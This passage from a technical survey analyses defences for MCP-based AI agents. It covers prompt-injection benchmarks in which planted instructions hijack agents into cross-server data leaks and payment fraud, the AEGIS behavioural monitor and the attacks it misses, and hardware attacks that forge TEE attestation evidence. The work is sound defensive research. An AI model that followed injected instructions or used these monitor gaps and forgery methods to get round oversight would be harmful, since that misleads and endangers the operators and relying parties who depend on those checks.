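| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

Omega's error messages let the models try again, which helped all three. But GPT OSS 120B recovered only about a third of the performance it had lost, and the smallest model recovered less than a sixth. An attacker who only wants to stop the company's invoices from being paid can therefore still do a lot of damage. The experiments didn't test the rules in a clean context, so they don't show how often the rules block legitimate work.

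None of these results depended on attestation. The tested prototype lacked trusted boot, and the same rules would have blocked the same calls on an ordinary server.

How much such rules add also depends on the agent. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that the Omega researchers adapted, ran 17 attack types 15 times each on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, the coding tool Cursor and an OpenAI product. Ordinary prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Desktop but always succeeded against Cursor, so Omega's baseline of about 98% is not typical of every agent. However, attacks on the protocol and on the host application worked against all three products, so a more resistant model doesn't solve the whole problem.

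### AttestMCP and its 847 scenarios

AttestMCP, which Maloyan and Namiot published in January 2026, uses certificates and restrictions on data flow. It adds four main protections to MCP:

- A capability certificate limits the kinds of function that a server may offer.
- A code computed with a secret key shows which server sent a message and that nobody altered it. A timestamp and nonce prevent replay.
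- A tag marks text that a server wants the language model to process, so that the application can distinguish it from the user's own words.
- Isolation stops information from one server reaching another unless the user agrees.

None of these protections uses hardware evidence.

The tags address an MCP feature called *sampling*, which lets a tool server submit a prompt for the agent's model to run. A malicious server could label its prompt as the user's. Maloyan and Namiot checked three applications (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) and found that none showed users which prompts came from a server.

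Maloyan and Namiot then built 847 attack scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing benchmarks and writing 137 for MCP. The attacker controlled one server or planted text in material that a server retrieved. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools directly, without MCP.

| Attack type | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
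| Manipulated tool replies | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack on one server through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | – | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot didn't switch the protections off one at a time, so we have to infer what each contributed. Message codes can't do much against a malicious server, which has its own key and can correctly sign a harmful reply. Certificates can stop a server from using sampling without permission, and tags can show the application where a prompt came from. These two protections could explain most of the fall in the sampling row. Isolation is the obvious explanation for the fall in attacks between servers.

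The first two rows are harder to explain. A document contains the same hidden instruction whether or not the server that retrieved it has a certificate. Maloyan and Namiot themselves say that a protocol can't solve this problem. Many of these attacks may have needed a second server to cause harm, in which case isolation would have blocked them, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

The isolation results also contain an inconsistency. A separate table gives these figures for attacks between servers:

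| Isolation | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User decides | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP lets the user decide by default, so we'd expect an attack success rate near 31.7%. The reported rate is 8.7%, the figure for strict isolation. If the test used strict isolation, the low rate came with the loss of about a third of tasks. The test may instead have treated the user as refusing every harmful request, which would have the same effect as a ban. Maloyan and Namiot say they assumed users read each prompt carefully, and they warn that real users may come to click "Allow" out of habit.

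The overall figures are also slightly inconsistent. Any mix of the four attack types that averages 52.8% without the defence must average at least 13.7% with it, but the paper reports 12.4%. The difference is small and doesn't affect the general conclusion that the defence helped.

The invoice agent shows why asking the user for permission may not work. It has to take an account number from a document server and give it to a payment server, so every legitimate invoice would produce a request. The user would soon learn to approve these requests, and nothing in them would reveal that a fraudster had changed the account number. Strict isolation would stop the fraud, but it would also prevent the agent from paying legitimate invoices.

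Isolation worked much better than a written instruction. When Maloyan and Namiot told the models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the attack success rate fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. This agrees with Omega's test of forbidden files.

All three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) date from 2024, so neither the 52.8% nor the 12.4% is a good estimate for current agents. The attacks also weren't designed to get around AttestMCP. An attacker who knew about the isolation prompts could, for instance, word an injection to make the transfer look routine to the user.

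### What the current MCP specification has changed

The July 2026 version of MCP addresses part of the sampling problem. Servers can no longer send unsolicited requests to the agent's side. According to Model Context Protocol, a server that needs more information must now request it in its reply to a tool call, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer.

According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers should not add sampling to new software and should connect directly to a model provider instead. Existing software can keep using sampling for at least twelve months. AttestMCP's highest attack rate, 67.2%, therefore applies to a feature that should gradually disappear.

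The other two weaknesses remain. The changelog lists no capability certificates, signed messages or isolation between servers. Servers should now report their own name and version with each result, but Model Context Protocol (2026) states that the protocol doesn't verify this information and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions.

Removing sessions may also have created a small new risk. A server that needs to keep information between calls can now give the model an identifier, which the model passes back later. This identifier is in the same context as text from other servers, so a malicious server could try to get the model to reveal it. The damage would depend on whether the first server checks who is using the identifier.

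The identity work planned in the Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 focuses on ways for software to prove its identity and exchange credentials. "Human-presence attestation", which would show whether a person is using the client, is only under discussion. It would use "attestation" in yet another sense, and it would not identify the program a tool server is running.

### Testing a list of permitted tools

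Metere's *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, published in May 2026, describes a design that combines a signed file about each server with a fixed list of the tools that an agent may use there. The design arose because Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without gaining access to every function they offered.

When the agent requests a tool, the software compares the tool's name with the list. If the list contains only "list_labels" and "create_draft", a request for "delete_everything" fails before any data leaves the machine. The software separately checks the server using the signed file, which it rejects if, for example, the signing key has expired or the server's clearance is too low for the data.

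Metere first tried 31 handwritten variations on tool names. Some joined a forbidden command to a permitted one, and others used invisible characters or letters from another alphabet. The software refused all 31 without making a network connection. It also refused 12 invalid signed files and accepted two valid ones.

A small language model, Llama 3.2, then generated 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 different forged files as further attacks, and the software again rejected every one.

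These large numbers add very little evidence. The software accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches an entry on the list, so it will refuse any other string. The forged files lacked valid signatures because the model had no access to a trusted private key. Metere acknowledges that the quality of the attacking model makes no difference to the result. The test therefore gives good evidence that the code performs two simple checks correctly, but almost none about how an agent behaves with the tools it is allowed to use.

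The tests did find one real mistake. An earlier version of the software didn't check whether a signed file belonged to the server that presented it. Metere fixed this by letting the signer include a list of permitted hosts. The list is optional, though, and a file without one is still valid for any host.

In a test with Gmail's real server, Enclawed allowed a listed tool and blocked an unlisted one. Google doesn't publish the signed file that Metere proposes, so Enclawed relied on its own signed description of the connection. The unlisted tool was blocked because of the list, not because of a file signed by the tool provider. Checking such a file, which is what Metere calls attestation, was tested only on simulated servers.

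A permitted tool can still cause harm. If the list includes "create_draft", an injected instruction could make the agent put confidential information in a draft, because the list controls which tools the agent can use but not what it writes. A server could also change what a permitted tool does after the software has admitted it. Metere leaves both problems to other software. Unlike the Omega researchers, Metere does not report how the restrictions affect an agent's ability to complete tasks.

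### AEGIS and behavioural attestation

Li and colleagues address this kind of problem with AEGIS, a system that monitors what an agent does with its access. It is for research computing clusters, where many people's jobs share machines and storage. An agent there may have permission to read several projects' data, so an attacker who hijacks it with a planted instruction can read that data without stealing a password.

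AEGIS uses *behavioural attestation*, in which software signs reports of an agent's actions and a verifier compares them with declared limits. It works as follows:

1. Someone declares which files the agent may open, which network addresses it may contact, which programs it may start and how much data it may send. Users can write these limits themselves, adapt a template, or have a language model infer them from the task. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the agent's job so that nobody can substitute looser ones.
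2. A small eBPF program in the kernel monitors six *system calls*, which are requests that a program makes to the operating system. They cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a network address, sending data and starting another program.
3. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a report of the agent's file access and data volumes, along with a hash of its process state.
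4. A central verifier compares the report with the declared limits. It also looks for links between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads soon afterwards.
5. If the agent has exceeded a limit, AEGIS responds according to severity. It can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks three times each on a real machine:

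| Attack | How it works | Detected | Typical data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | An attacker hides instructions in research data | 3 of 3 | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder | 3 of 3 | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns hidden instructions | 3 of 3 | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One agent leaves data where another can collect and send it | 3 of 3 | 503 bytes |

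The median delay was about 0.5 seconds in every case because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting period. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. With ten reports a second, it fell to about 0.05 seconds, but the verifier's processor use rose more than tenfold, though it stayed below half a percent.

The leaks were small because of the attacks that Li and colleagues chose, and AEGIS doesn't guarantee that others would be. Even 68 bytes can hold a password or secret key, and an attack sending data at one gigabit per second could leak about 60 megabytes in half a second. The measured delay also excludes the time needed to stop the job after AEGIS detects the attack. AEGIS therefore limits a leak but can't prevent its first part, while a gate like Omega's blocks a forbidden call before it happens.

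To find out which checks mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time in a separate, simulated test:

| Version of AEGIS | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4 of 4 |
| Without limits on data volume | 3 of 4 |
| Without checks for sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
| Without comparisons between agents | 3 of 4 |
| Without known injection patterns | 3 of 4 |
| Only basic limits on file paths | 0 of 4 |

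The AEGIS study is the only one of the four that separates its mechanisms in this way. In its tests, basic limits on file paths were not enough, and each extra check caught an attack the others missed. But the study used four attacks that matched its four checks, so it doesn't show how AEGIS would handle a fifth attack.

In the simulated test, AEGIS needed a list of known attacks to detect the compromised tool, although Li and colleagues argue that declared limits are better than such lists because attackers can disguise an attack to avoid a list. The list is also off by default. On the real machine, limits on sensitive files and outgoing data caught a version of the same attack, so the need for the list may depend on how the attack works.

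Three simpler defences (network monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing) each detected two of the four attacks in simulation. Monitoring each agent separately detected none.

### False alarms

AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, some of which came close to the limits. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. If the actions were independent and each had a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be

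(1 − p)⁴².

This is 5% when p is about 0.069, so a false-alarm rate of nearly 7% is compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day could cause almost 70 false alarms daily, and the serious ones would suspend its job.

Actions in the same workflow probably aren't independent, because they share the same limits and similar files. If we count each workflow as one trial, the upper bound on the share of workflows with a false alarm is about 39%. Only a much larger test with ordinary users could show whether the true rate is low enough for daily use.

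### Why AEGIS depends on administrators and on the declared limits

AEGIS trusts the kernel, the collector and the scheduling software, all of which the cluster's administrators control. An administrator could switch off the eBPF program or sign a false report. Confidential VMs have almost the opposite trust model, because they aim to protect an agent from the people who run the machine.

That choice makes sense for a cluster defending itself. AEGIS needs to identify the user who started each job, track agents across machines and stop jobs that break their limits, which administrators can already do. But a hospital that sends patient records to the cluster gets no independent assurance from the signed reports. The hospital must either trust the administrators or get hardware evidence that the right kernel and collector are running. As in Grimlock, a kernel bug could still defeat the monitor.

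The declared limits matter just as much. Li and colleagues say that an action counts as a violation only if the limits exclude it, and they recommend human review for high-security work. Suppose an agent may read a folder of patient records and send up to a megabyte a day to its model provider. If a planted instruction makes it include one patient's record in an unrelated request to the provider, it violates no limit, because the file, the address and the amount of data are all permitted.

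AEGIS would have the same difficulty with the invoice agent. It could detect that the agent had connected to the payments company and sent a few kilobytes, but it could not read the account number, because the agent's software encrypts the request before handing it to the operating system. A payment to the fraudster would look much like a payment to the supplier. A policy gate that reads the tool call before encryption can distinguish the two if it has a reliable list of suppliers.

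### What attestation and policy each contribute

Mechanisms that restrict or monitor actions account for most of the results in the four studies:

| Design | What probably did most of the work | Contribution of hardware evidence to the attack results |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | Rules for each tool call, plus user confirmation for transfers | None |
| AttestMCP | Isolation between servers, and tags on their prompts | Not used |
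| Attested Tool-Server Admission | Exact lists of tools, and signature checks | Not used |
| AEGIS | Limits on files, connections and data, with some attack patterns | Not used |

Remote attestation is meant to stop attackers who tamper with the defence itself, and none of the four experiments included such attackers. The main threat in each was a planted instruction, a malicious tool server or a forged document. The results therefore don't show that attestation is useless.

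For example, an administrator at the cloud company could change the guitar rule's limit from one to 100, and the gate would then allow the second purchase. If the evidence includes a hash of the policy, the agent operator can detect the change and refuse to send the request. The earlier guardrail experiment supports this use, since attestation detected every altered program.

A better experiment would test both kinds of attacker against the same agent under three conditions: no protection, a policy gate alone, and a gate whose code and rules the relying party can verify through attestation. We'd expect the gate alone to stop many planted instructions but to fail when an administrator edits its rules. Adding attestation should stop the administrator's attack but no more of the planted instructions. None of the four studies made this comparison, so they can't show how much protection a gate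 and attestation provide together in practice.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes a design that combines the two for individual MCP calls. Protected hardware handles the call and produces a signed record of which tools ran and the policy decision. Anyone with the record can check it later against the hardware's root of trust. This suits the current version of MCP because the evidence stays useful even when each call goes to a different copy of a server.

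If two copies of a gate enforce a rule that counts calls but keep separate counts, each could treat the same request as the agent's first purchase and issue a valid record, and the customer would receive two guitars. To prevent this, the copies would have to share one count and protect it from rollback, and the evidence for each call would have to show which count value the gate used.

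## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

The proofs for Omega and TLSLatch assume that nobody can forge attestation evidence. In laboratories, researchers have forged it on Intel and AMD servers, in some cases with parts that cost less than $200. Some of these attacks require a few minutes of physical access to the machine, while others require only the control over software that every infrastructure provider already has.

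### What an attacker gains

Suppose the payments company accepts requests only from agents whose policy gate it has checked through attestation. An attacker who holds a valid attestation key k can run an agent with no gate, on an ordinary computer, and produce

evidence = Sign_k(the approved gate's measurements, the payments company's nonce, H(cb)),

where cb is the channel-binding value of the attacker's own connection. The signature leads back to the manufacturer, the nonce is fresh, the binding value matches and the measurements are the expected ones. Unlike a relay attack, this doesn't require the approved software to be running anywhere.

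The key can come from a machine that the payments company has never dealt with. If a verifier accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, an attacker who steals a key from one such processor can deceive every relying party that uses that verifier.

An attacker who can alter protected memory may not need the signing key, because they can replace the recorded measurement so that genuine hardware signs a false one. If they gain access after the signing, the evidence is accurate about what the machine loaded, but they can still read the invoices or rewrite the gate's rules.

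### Five attacks on server memory

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor, but the encrypted data is stored in ordinary memory modules, where someone with access to the machine can interfere with it. Four of the five main attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its socket. Teams led from KU Leuven developed BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail.

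| Attack | Platform | Cost of parts | Forged or bypassed attestation? | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Yes | Firmware update |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | $50 | Yes, on both | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |
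| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | Yes, on Intel TDX | Out of scope |

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses referred to the same memory location and the attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected address. This bypassed SEV-SNP's attestation. CyberInsider reports that AMD's firmware update checks the memory configuration when the machine boots.

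Battering RAM gets around that fix because its interposer starts interfering only after the machine has booted. According to the conference abstract, reproduced in cysecstream (2026), the researchers extracted SGX's provisioning key and completely bypassed attestation on an updated SEV-SNP machine. KU Leuven says the attack required limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that observe memory traffic without changing it. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers recovered keys by recognising repeated ciphertexts, without breaking the encryption itself. People had considered such attacks too expensive for most criminals because earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built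 their equipment from second-hand parts.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a signing key, and TEE.fail took about 15. The WireTap team used forged evidence to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential in SGX, and received the network's secret seed. The TEE.fail team produced TDX evidence with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

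Updating the machine would not have prevented this, because Chuang and colleagues took the Intel key from a server whose status was fully up to date. They also presented evidence from an NVIDIA confidential GPU in a different computer as their own. A web interface for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation even though its workload ran with no TEE protection.

Their result on AMD was narrower. They extracted signing keys from the widely used OpenSSL library inside a confidential VM, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. This bears on the IETF argument about whether a server's TLS key can leak while its attestation key stays safe, because an ordinary signing key leaked by itself in the laboratory. However, an attacker with an interposer might well go after the connection's other secrets too.

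DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because old data still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it in two ways on Intel TDX:

- They started a confidential VM of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's software then issued valid evidence containing the false measurement.
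- They switched on debugging in someone else's confidential VM, which let the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

An attacker needs one brief visit to install the DDRop interposer and does everything else through software. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which a careful customer might have noticed, but DDRop runs at full speed. SC Media describes its effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

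When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because well-forged evidence looks genuine to the relying party.

### Attacks that need only software

AMD and Intel design their TEEs to withstand a malicious infrastructure provider that controls the machine's firmware and hypervisor. An attack that uses only this control therefore defeats a protection the TEEs were designed to provide.

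In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that exploits how AMD processors set up their internal memory routing at boot. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious cloud host could read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports, with a 100% success rate and no physical access. The researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD accepted the flaw, gave it a CVE number and released firmware updates, including for two earlier generations.

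Another attack through the same routing system followed in September. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can again pass the security processor's startup checks while leaving important memory protections unset, and then forge valid reports. A relying party that required the Fabricked update in spring would still have had reason to doubt the reports by autumn.

BadFuse, from May 2026, goes deeper. AMD derives its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware should not endanger newer versions. Slightly simplified, each chip has a secret root seed, and

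s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware version v receives a key derived from s_v. It can apply the hash function H repeatedly to derive the keys of older versions, but it cannot reverse H to derive those of newer ones. An attacker who takes over version 3 therefore shouldn't be able to sign as version 8.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to recover the root seed on EPYC Milan, AMD's first server processors with SEV-SNP. The seed let them compute the key for any firmware version, so a verifier gains no protection by requiring the latest firmware.

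AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This reply is weak because the vulnerable code is in read-only memory that AMD can't change after manufacture, and under AMD's own threat model, an attacker can reinstall old firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a cautious relying party could refuse evidence from those chips and accept evidence from later ones.

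### Side channels

A side channel reveals information about protected data indirectly, such as through timing, power use or the order in which a program accesses memory. An observer can learn secrets this way without changing the program, and the program's evidence remains genuine.

An attack can use physical access, a side channel, or both. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues physically tapped the connection to memory to learn which addresses an enclave used. TDXRay uses software on the host to get similar information, tracing a TDX machine's memory use down to individual *cache lines*, the small blocks in which a processor fetches data. TEE.fail is also a side-channel attack, but it reveals an attestation key, which the attacker can then use to forge evidence.

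Patterns in an agent's encrypted data and traffic can matter as much as the data itself. Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of TEE flaws, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. Someone watching the network can see when the invoice agent contacts the payments company and roughly how much data it sends. If the agent makes contact once per invoice, a competitor could count the purchases of the company that runs the agent without breaking any encryption.

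In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD calls the techniques in that study known and out of scope, and advises developers to write *constant-time* code, in which running time and memory use don't depend on secrets. This is established practice for cryptographic libraries, but it is much harder for an agent, which is meant to act differently depending on what it reads. Padding messages to a fixed size and sending them on a schedule would hide some traffic patterns, but add delay and extra data.

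### The dispute over physical access

The manufacturers say that the interposer attacks do not violate any guarantee they made. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. It pointed out that its 2021 paper had already described this type of memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against physical attackers. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model and states that AMD plans no mitigations.

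The exclusion has an engineering reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, the older SGX on personal computers had stronger memory protection but could cover only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers. They regard encryption that is both strong and scalable as an open research problem.

Researchers answer that customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever holds the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that physical access is realistic for a rogue technician, someone who tampers with a server in transit, or a police force with a court order.

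The manufacturers' documents do explicitly exclude physical attacks, but the exclusion takes away much of the protection relying parties want, because an infrastructure provider owns its machines and can open them. Current hardware protects against the provider's remote administrators, provided that the firmware has no flaw like Fabricked and that nobody tampers with the machine.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, holds a similar position. The Ritual engineer's review quotes Glaze as calling the removal of the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. Glaze considers the technology useful because it makes forcing a provider to hand over customers' data too expensive.

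### Three places to run the invoice agent

In a large cloud, an outsider can't easily reach the servers. According to the review, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and an interposer attack there would probably involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. Software attacks are a greater concern for the agent operator, because one privileged insider might carry them out. The risk is reasonable for an ordinary company's invoices if the provider installs updates quickly.

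At a small, unknown host, the owner can work on the machine unobserved for as long as they like. Attestation is the customer's main protection, and a DDRop device costs less than many invoices. Even an honest host's TDX evidence looks the same as an attacker's. After WireTap and TEE.fail, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than accept valid evidence alone. Agent operators should likewise restrict which hosts can handle data that a host would profit from stealing.

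**The agent operator's own hardware.** An operator that runs its own hardware has little need for protection from an infrastructure provider. But the payments company is in a worse position than with either kind of host, because it wants evidence that the operator's gate enforces a $10,000 limit, and the operator can put an interposer in the server. The finance manager with a shell company could run the agent without the gate and present forged evidence that the gate is there. Physical attacks therefore weaken attestation most where a relying party wants it to constrain the agent operator.

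### Firmware updates and key revocation

Updates work when the fault is in software. AMD patched BadRAM and Fabricked, and because the evidence includes the firmware version, a verifier's policy can reject old versions. But interposer attacks exploit the memory encryption engine itself. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change this engine with a microcode update, so the weakness remains for the life of the processor.

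One setting that helps is Intel's *cryptographic integrity* mode, which stores a short check value with each block of memory so that the processor can detect a block that someone modified or moved (Intel, 2026). Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It would also have stopped DDRop from switching on debugging in another customer's VM. It did not stop the forged measurement, because an old block with its old check value still passes the check.

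A more basic difficulty with revocation is that somebody must know which key has leaked, and a thief has no reason to report it. Even when a flaw is publicly known, vulnerable machines can remain trusted for a long time. Unmitigated Risk records that this lasted for months after two sets of SGX flaws in 2022. One of these flaws, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers forge attestations using only software, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI.

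A manufacturer could revoke every key from an affected processor model, but that would also shut out all the uncompromised machines. Issuing new keys to the same hardware wouldn't help against an attacker who still has an interposer.

### Evidence of who holds the machine

Since physical attacks depend on access, a relying party can ask for proof that the machine belongs to an organisation that guards it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple version. The organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The verifier first checks the attestation evidence as usual and then accepts the machine only if

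- the processor identifier in the manufacturer-backed evidence equals the identifier in the organisation's certificate; and
- the organisation has not revoked that certificate.

Checking the processor against the organisation's list stops an attacker from using a key extracted from their own server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor, which isn't on the list. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the check added about five milliseconds on Intel hardware.

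Several other mechanisms do a similar job:

| Mechanism | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only; not open to every owner |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and 300–550 ms |
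| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations together | Depends on people inspecting machines |

Support is still uneven. Microsoft's Azure includes a signature that identifies the machine as its own. When the Ritual engineer's review appeared, ordinary confidential VMs on Google Cloud had no such signature, and anybody could run Google's published firmware elsewhere and produce evidence that looked similar. Sakurai reports that Intel has since released its endorsement tools. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), submitted to the IETF, proposes a format for these endorsements.

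These proofs establish ownership more directly than location. If an organisation sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the buyer can attack a machine that still passes the check. An insider can also extract a key from a legitimately listed machine. Sakurai's threat model excludes this case and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. The relying party must therefore trust the infrastructure provider, which TEEs were meant to make unnecessary, though it at least knows which provider it is trusting.

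When the agent runs on its operator's own hardware, an ownership certificate would confirm only that the machine belongs to the party under suspicion. The payments company could instead require the gate to run at a provider both sides trust.

### Evidence from more than one manufacturer

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in an attestation protocol stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to certify a fake TEE. Requiring evidence from two manufacturers would keep either one from doing this alone.

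The benefit depends on what the relying party wants to protect. Suppose that an attacker can compromise each of N machines independently with probability p. If two gates must both approve a payment, one on Intel hardware and one on AMD, the attacker has to compromise both. If both gates can read the invoice, compromising either is enough to steal it:

chance of a false approval = pᴺ
chance of a leaked invoice = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

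With p = 5% and two machines, the chance of a false approval falls to 0.25%, but the chance of a leak rises to almost 10%. Real machines aren't fully independent, especially if the same provider owns both.

Comparing results also works better for an agent's policy gate than for its language model. Two copies of the gate should reach the same decision about the same request, so a disagreement is a clear warning. Disagreement between copies of the model is harder to interpret, because they may word a payment request differently or choose different tools even when nobody has attacked them.

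Asking for both Intel and NVIDIA evidence from one server doesn't provide this protection. The two chips do different jobs, so neither checks the other's work, and TEE.fail showed that forged Intel evidence can accompany genuine NVIDIA evidence from another computer. Omega's design includes a hash of the GPU's evidence in the processor's report, but an attacker who can forge the report can put any hash in it.

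Better hardware is some way off. AMD has announced chips with a built-in layer that detects tampering and stops the chip from booting, but they are for uses such as defence and networking equipment and are not server processors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD distinguishes tamper-resistant from tamper-proof.

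## What deployed services, standards and incidents show

Apple and Cohere both offer AI services in which the customer's software checks attestation evidence before sending a prompt. Apple's check runs automatically on ordinary iPhones. Both services protect the connection to a language model, which is only one of the connections an agent needs.

### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs models that are too large for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The servers need the user's data unencrypted to run a model on it, so Apple cannot use end-to-end encryption between users as it does for messages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an overview that the company published before the launch, describes this procedure:

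1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public log that it can extend but not rewrite unnoticed.
2. A server boots the release. Its Secure Enclave, a security processor of the kind found in iPhones, loads a list of permitted programs signed by Apple. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
3. The phone asks for available servers and gets a small selection.
4. The phone compares each server's attested measurements with the log and encrypts its request only to servers that match.
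5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Load balancers and other equipment along the way never hold the decryption keys.

Apple publishes the reference values, but it also writes the software, designs the processor and certifies each server's keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could cheat by certifying a key held outside any genuine server and using it to sign the measurements of a real release. The public log would not expose this, because it would already contain those measurements.

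Apple takes measures against physical attacks, which Intel's and AMD's protections exclude. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the checks that the server must pass before receiving a certificate. Apple also tries to limit what an attacker would gain from one compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and the request carries a credential that doesn't identify the user. If each phone encrypts its request to k of n servers, and those servers are selected without knowledge of who the user is, one compromised server can decrypt only about k/n of all requests, and the attacker can't choose which users are affected.

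A tool server for the invoice agent couldn't copy this last protection. A payments company has to know whose account to debit.

### Cohere's check for business customers

In Cohere's service, Model Vault Encrypted, a proxy program on the customer's machines checks the confidential VM's attestation evidence. The VM generates an encryption key pair when it starts and includes the public key in that evidence. Cohere says the private key never leaves protected memory. The proxy encrypts each prompt to the attested public key, so stealing the server's TLS certificate key would not be enough to read the prompt.

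Cohere publishes the reference values as signed policy releases in a public repository. For AMD machines, the proxy installs a release only after checking a signature that links it to the repository's release process and to Rekor, a public transparency log. For Intel machines, Cohere registers the policy with Intel's attestation service, and each token from that service includes the policy's hash.

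Cohere describes these checks as independent of Cohere, which is true of where they run. But Cohere also supplies the proxy, and a faulty or malicious proxy could accept any evidence. Cohere lists the server image, the container policy and the workload as open and reproducibly built. A customer who doesn't want to rely on Cohere's word has to examine the proxy as well as those three components.

### When the provider writes both the code and the expected hash

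Suppose an AI provider wants to read one customer's prompts. It builds a version of its software that secretly copies them, then adds that version's hash to the reference values it sends to this customer. Attestation succeeds because the hardware is genuine and the hash matches.

A public log makes this harder to hide. If the customer's software accepts only hashes in the log, the provider has to publish the hash of the malicious version where anybody can see it. Such logs usually combine their entries in a tree of hashes. For four releases with hashes r₁ to r₄, the root of the tree is

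root = H(H(r₁ ‖ r₂) ‖ H(r₃ ‖ r₄)).

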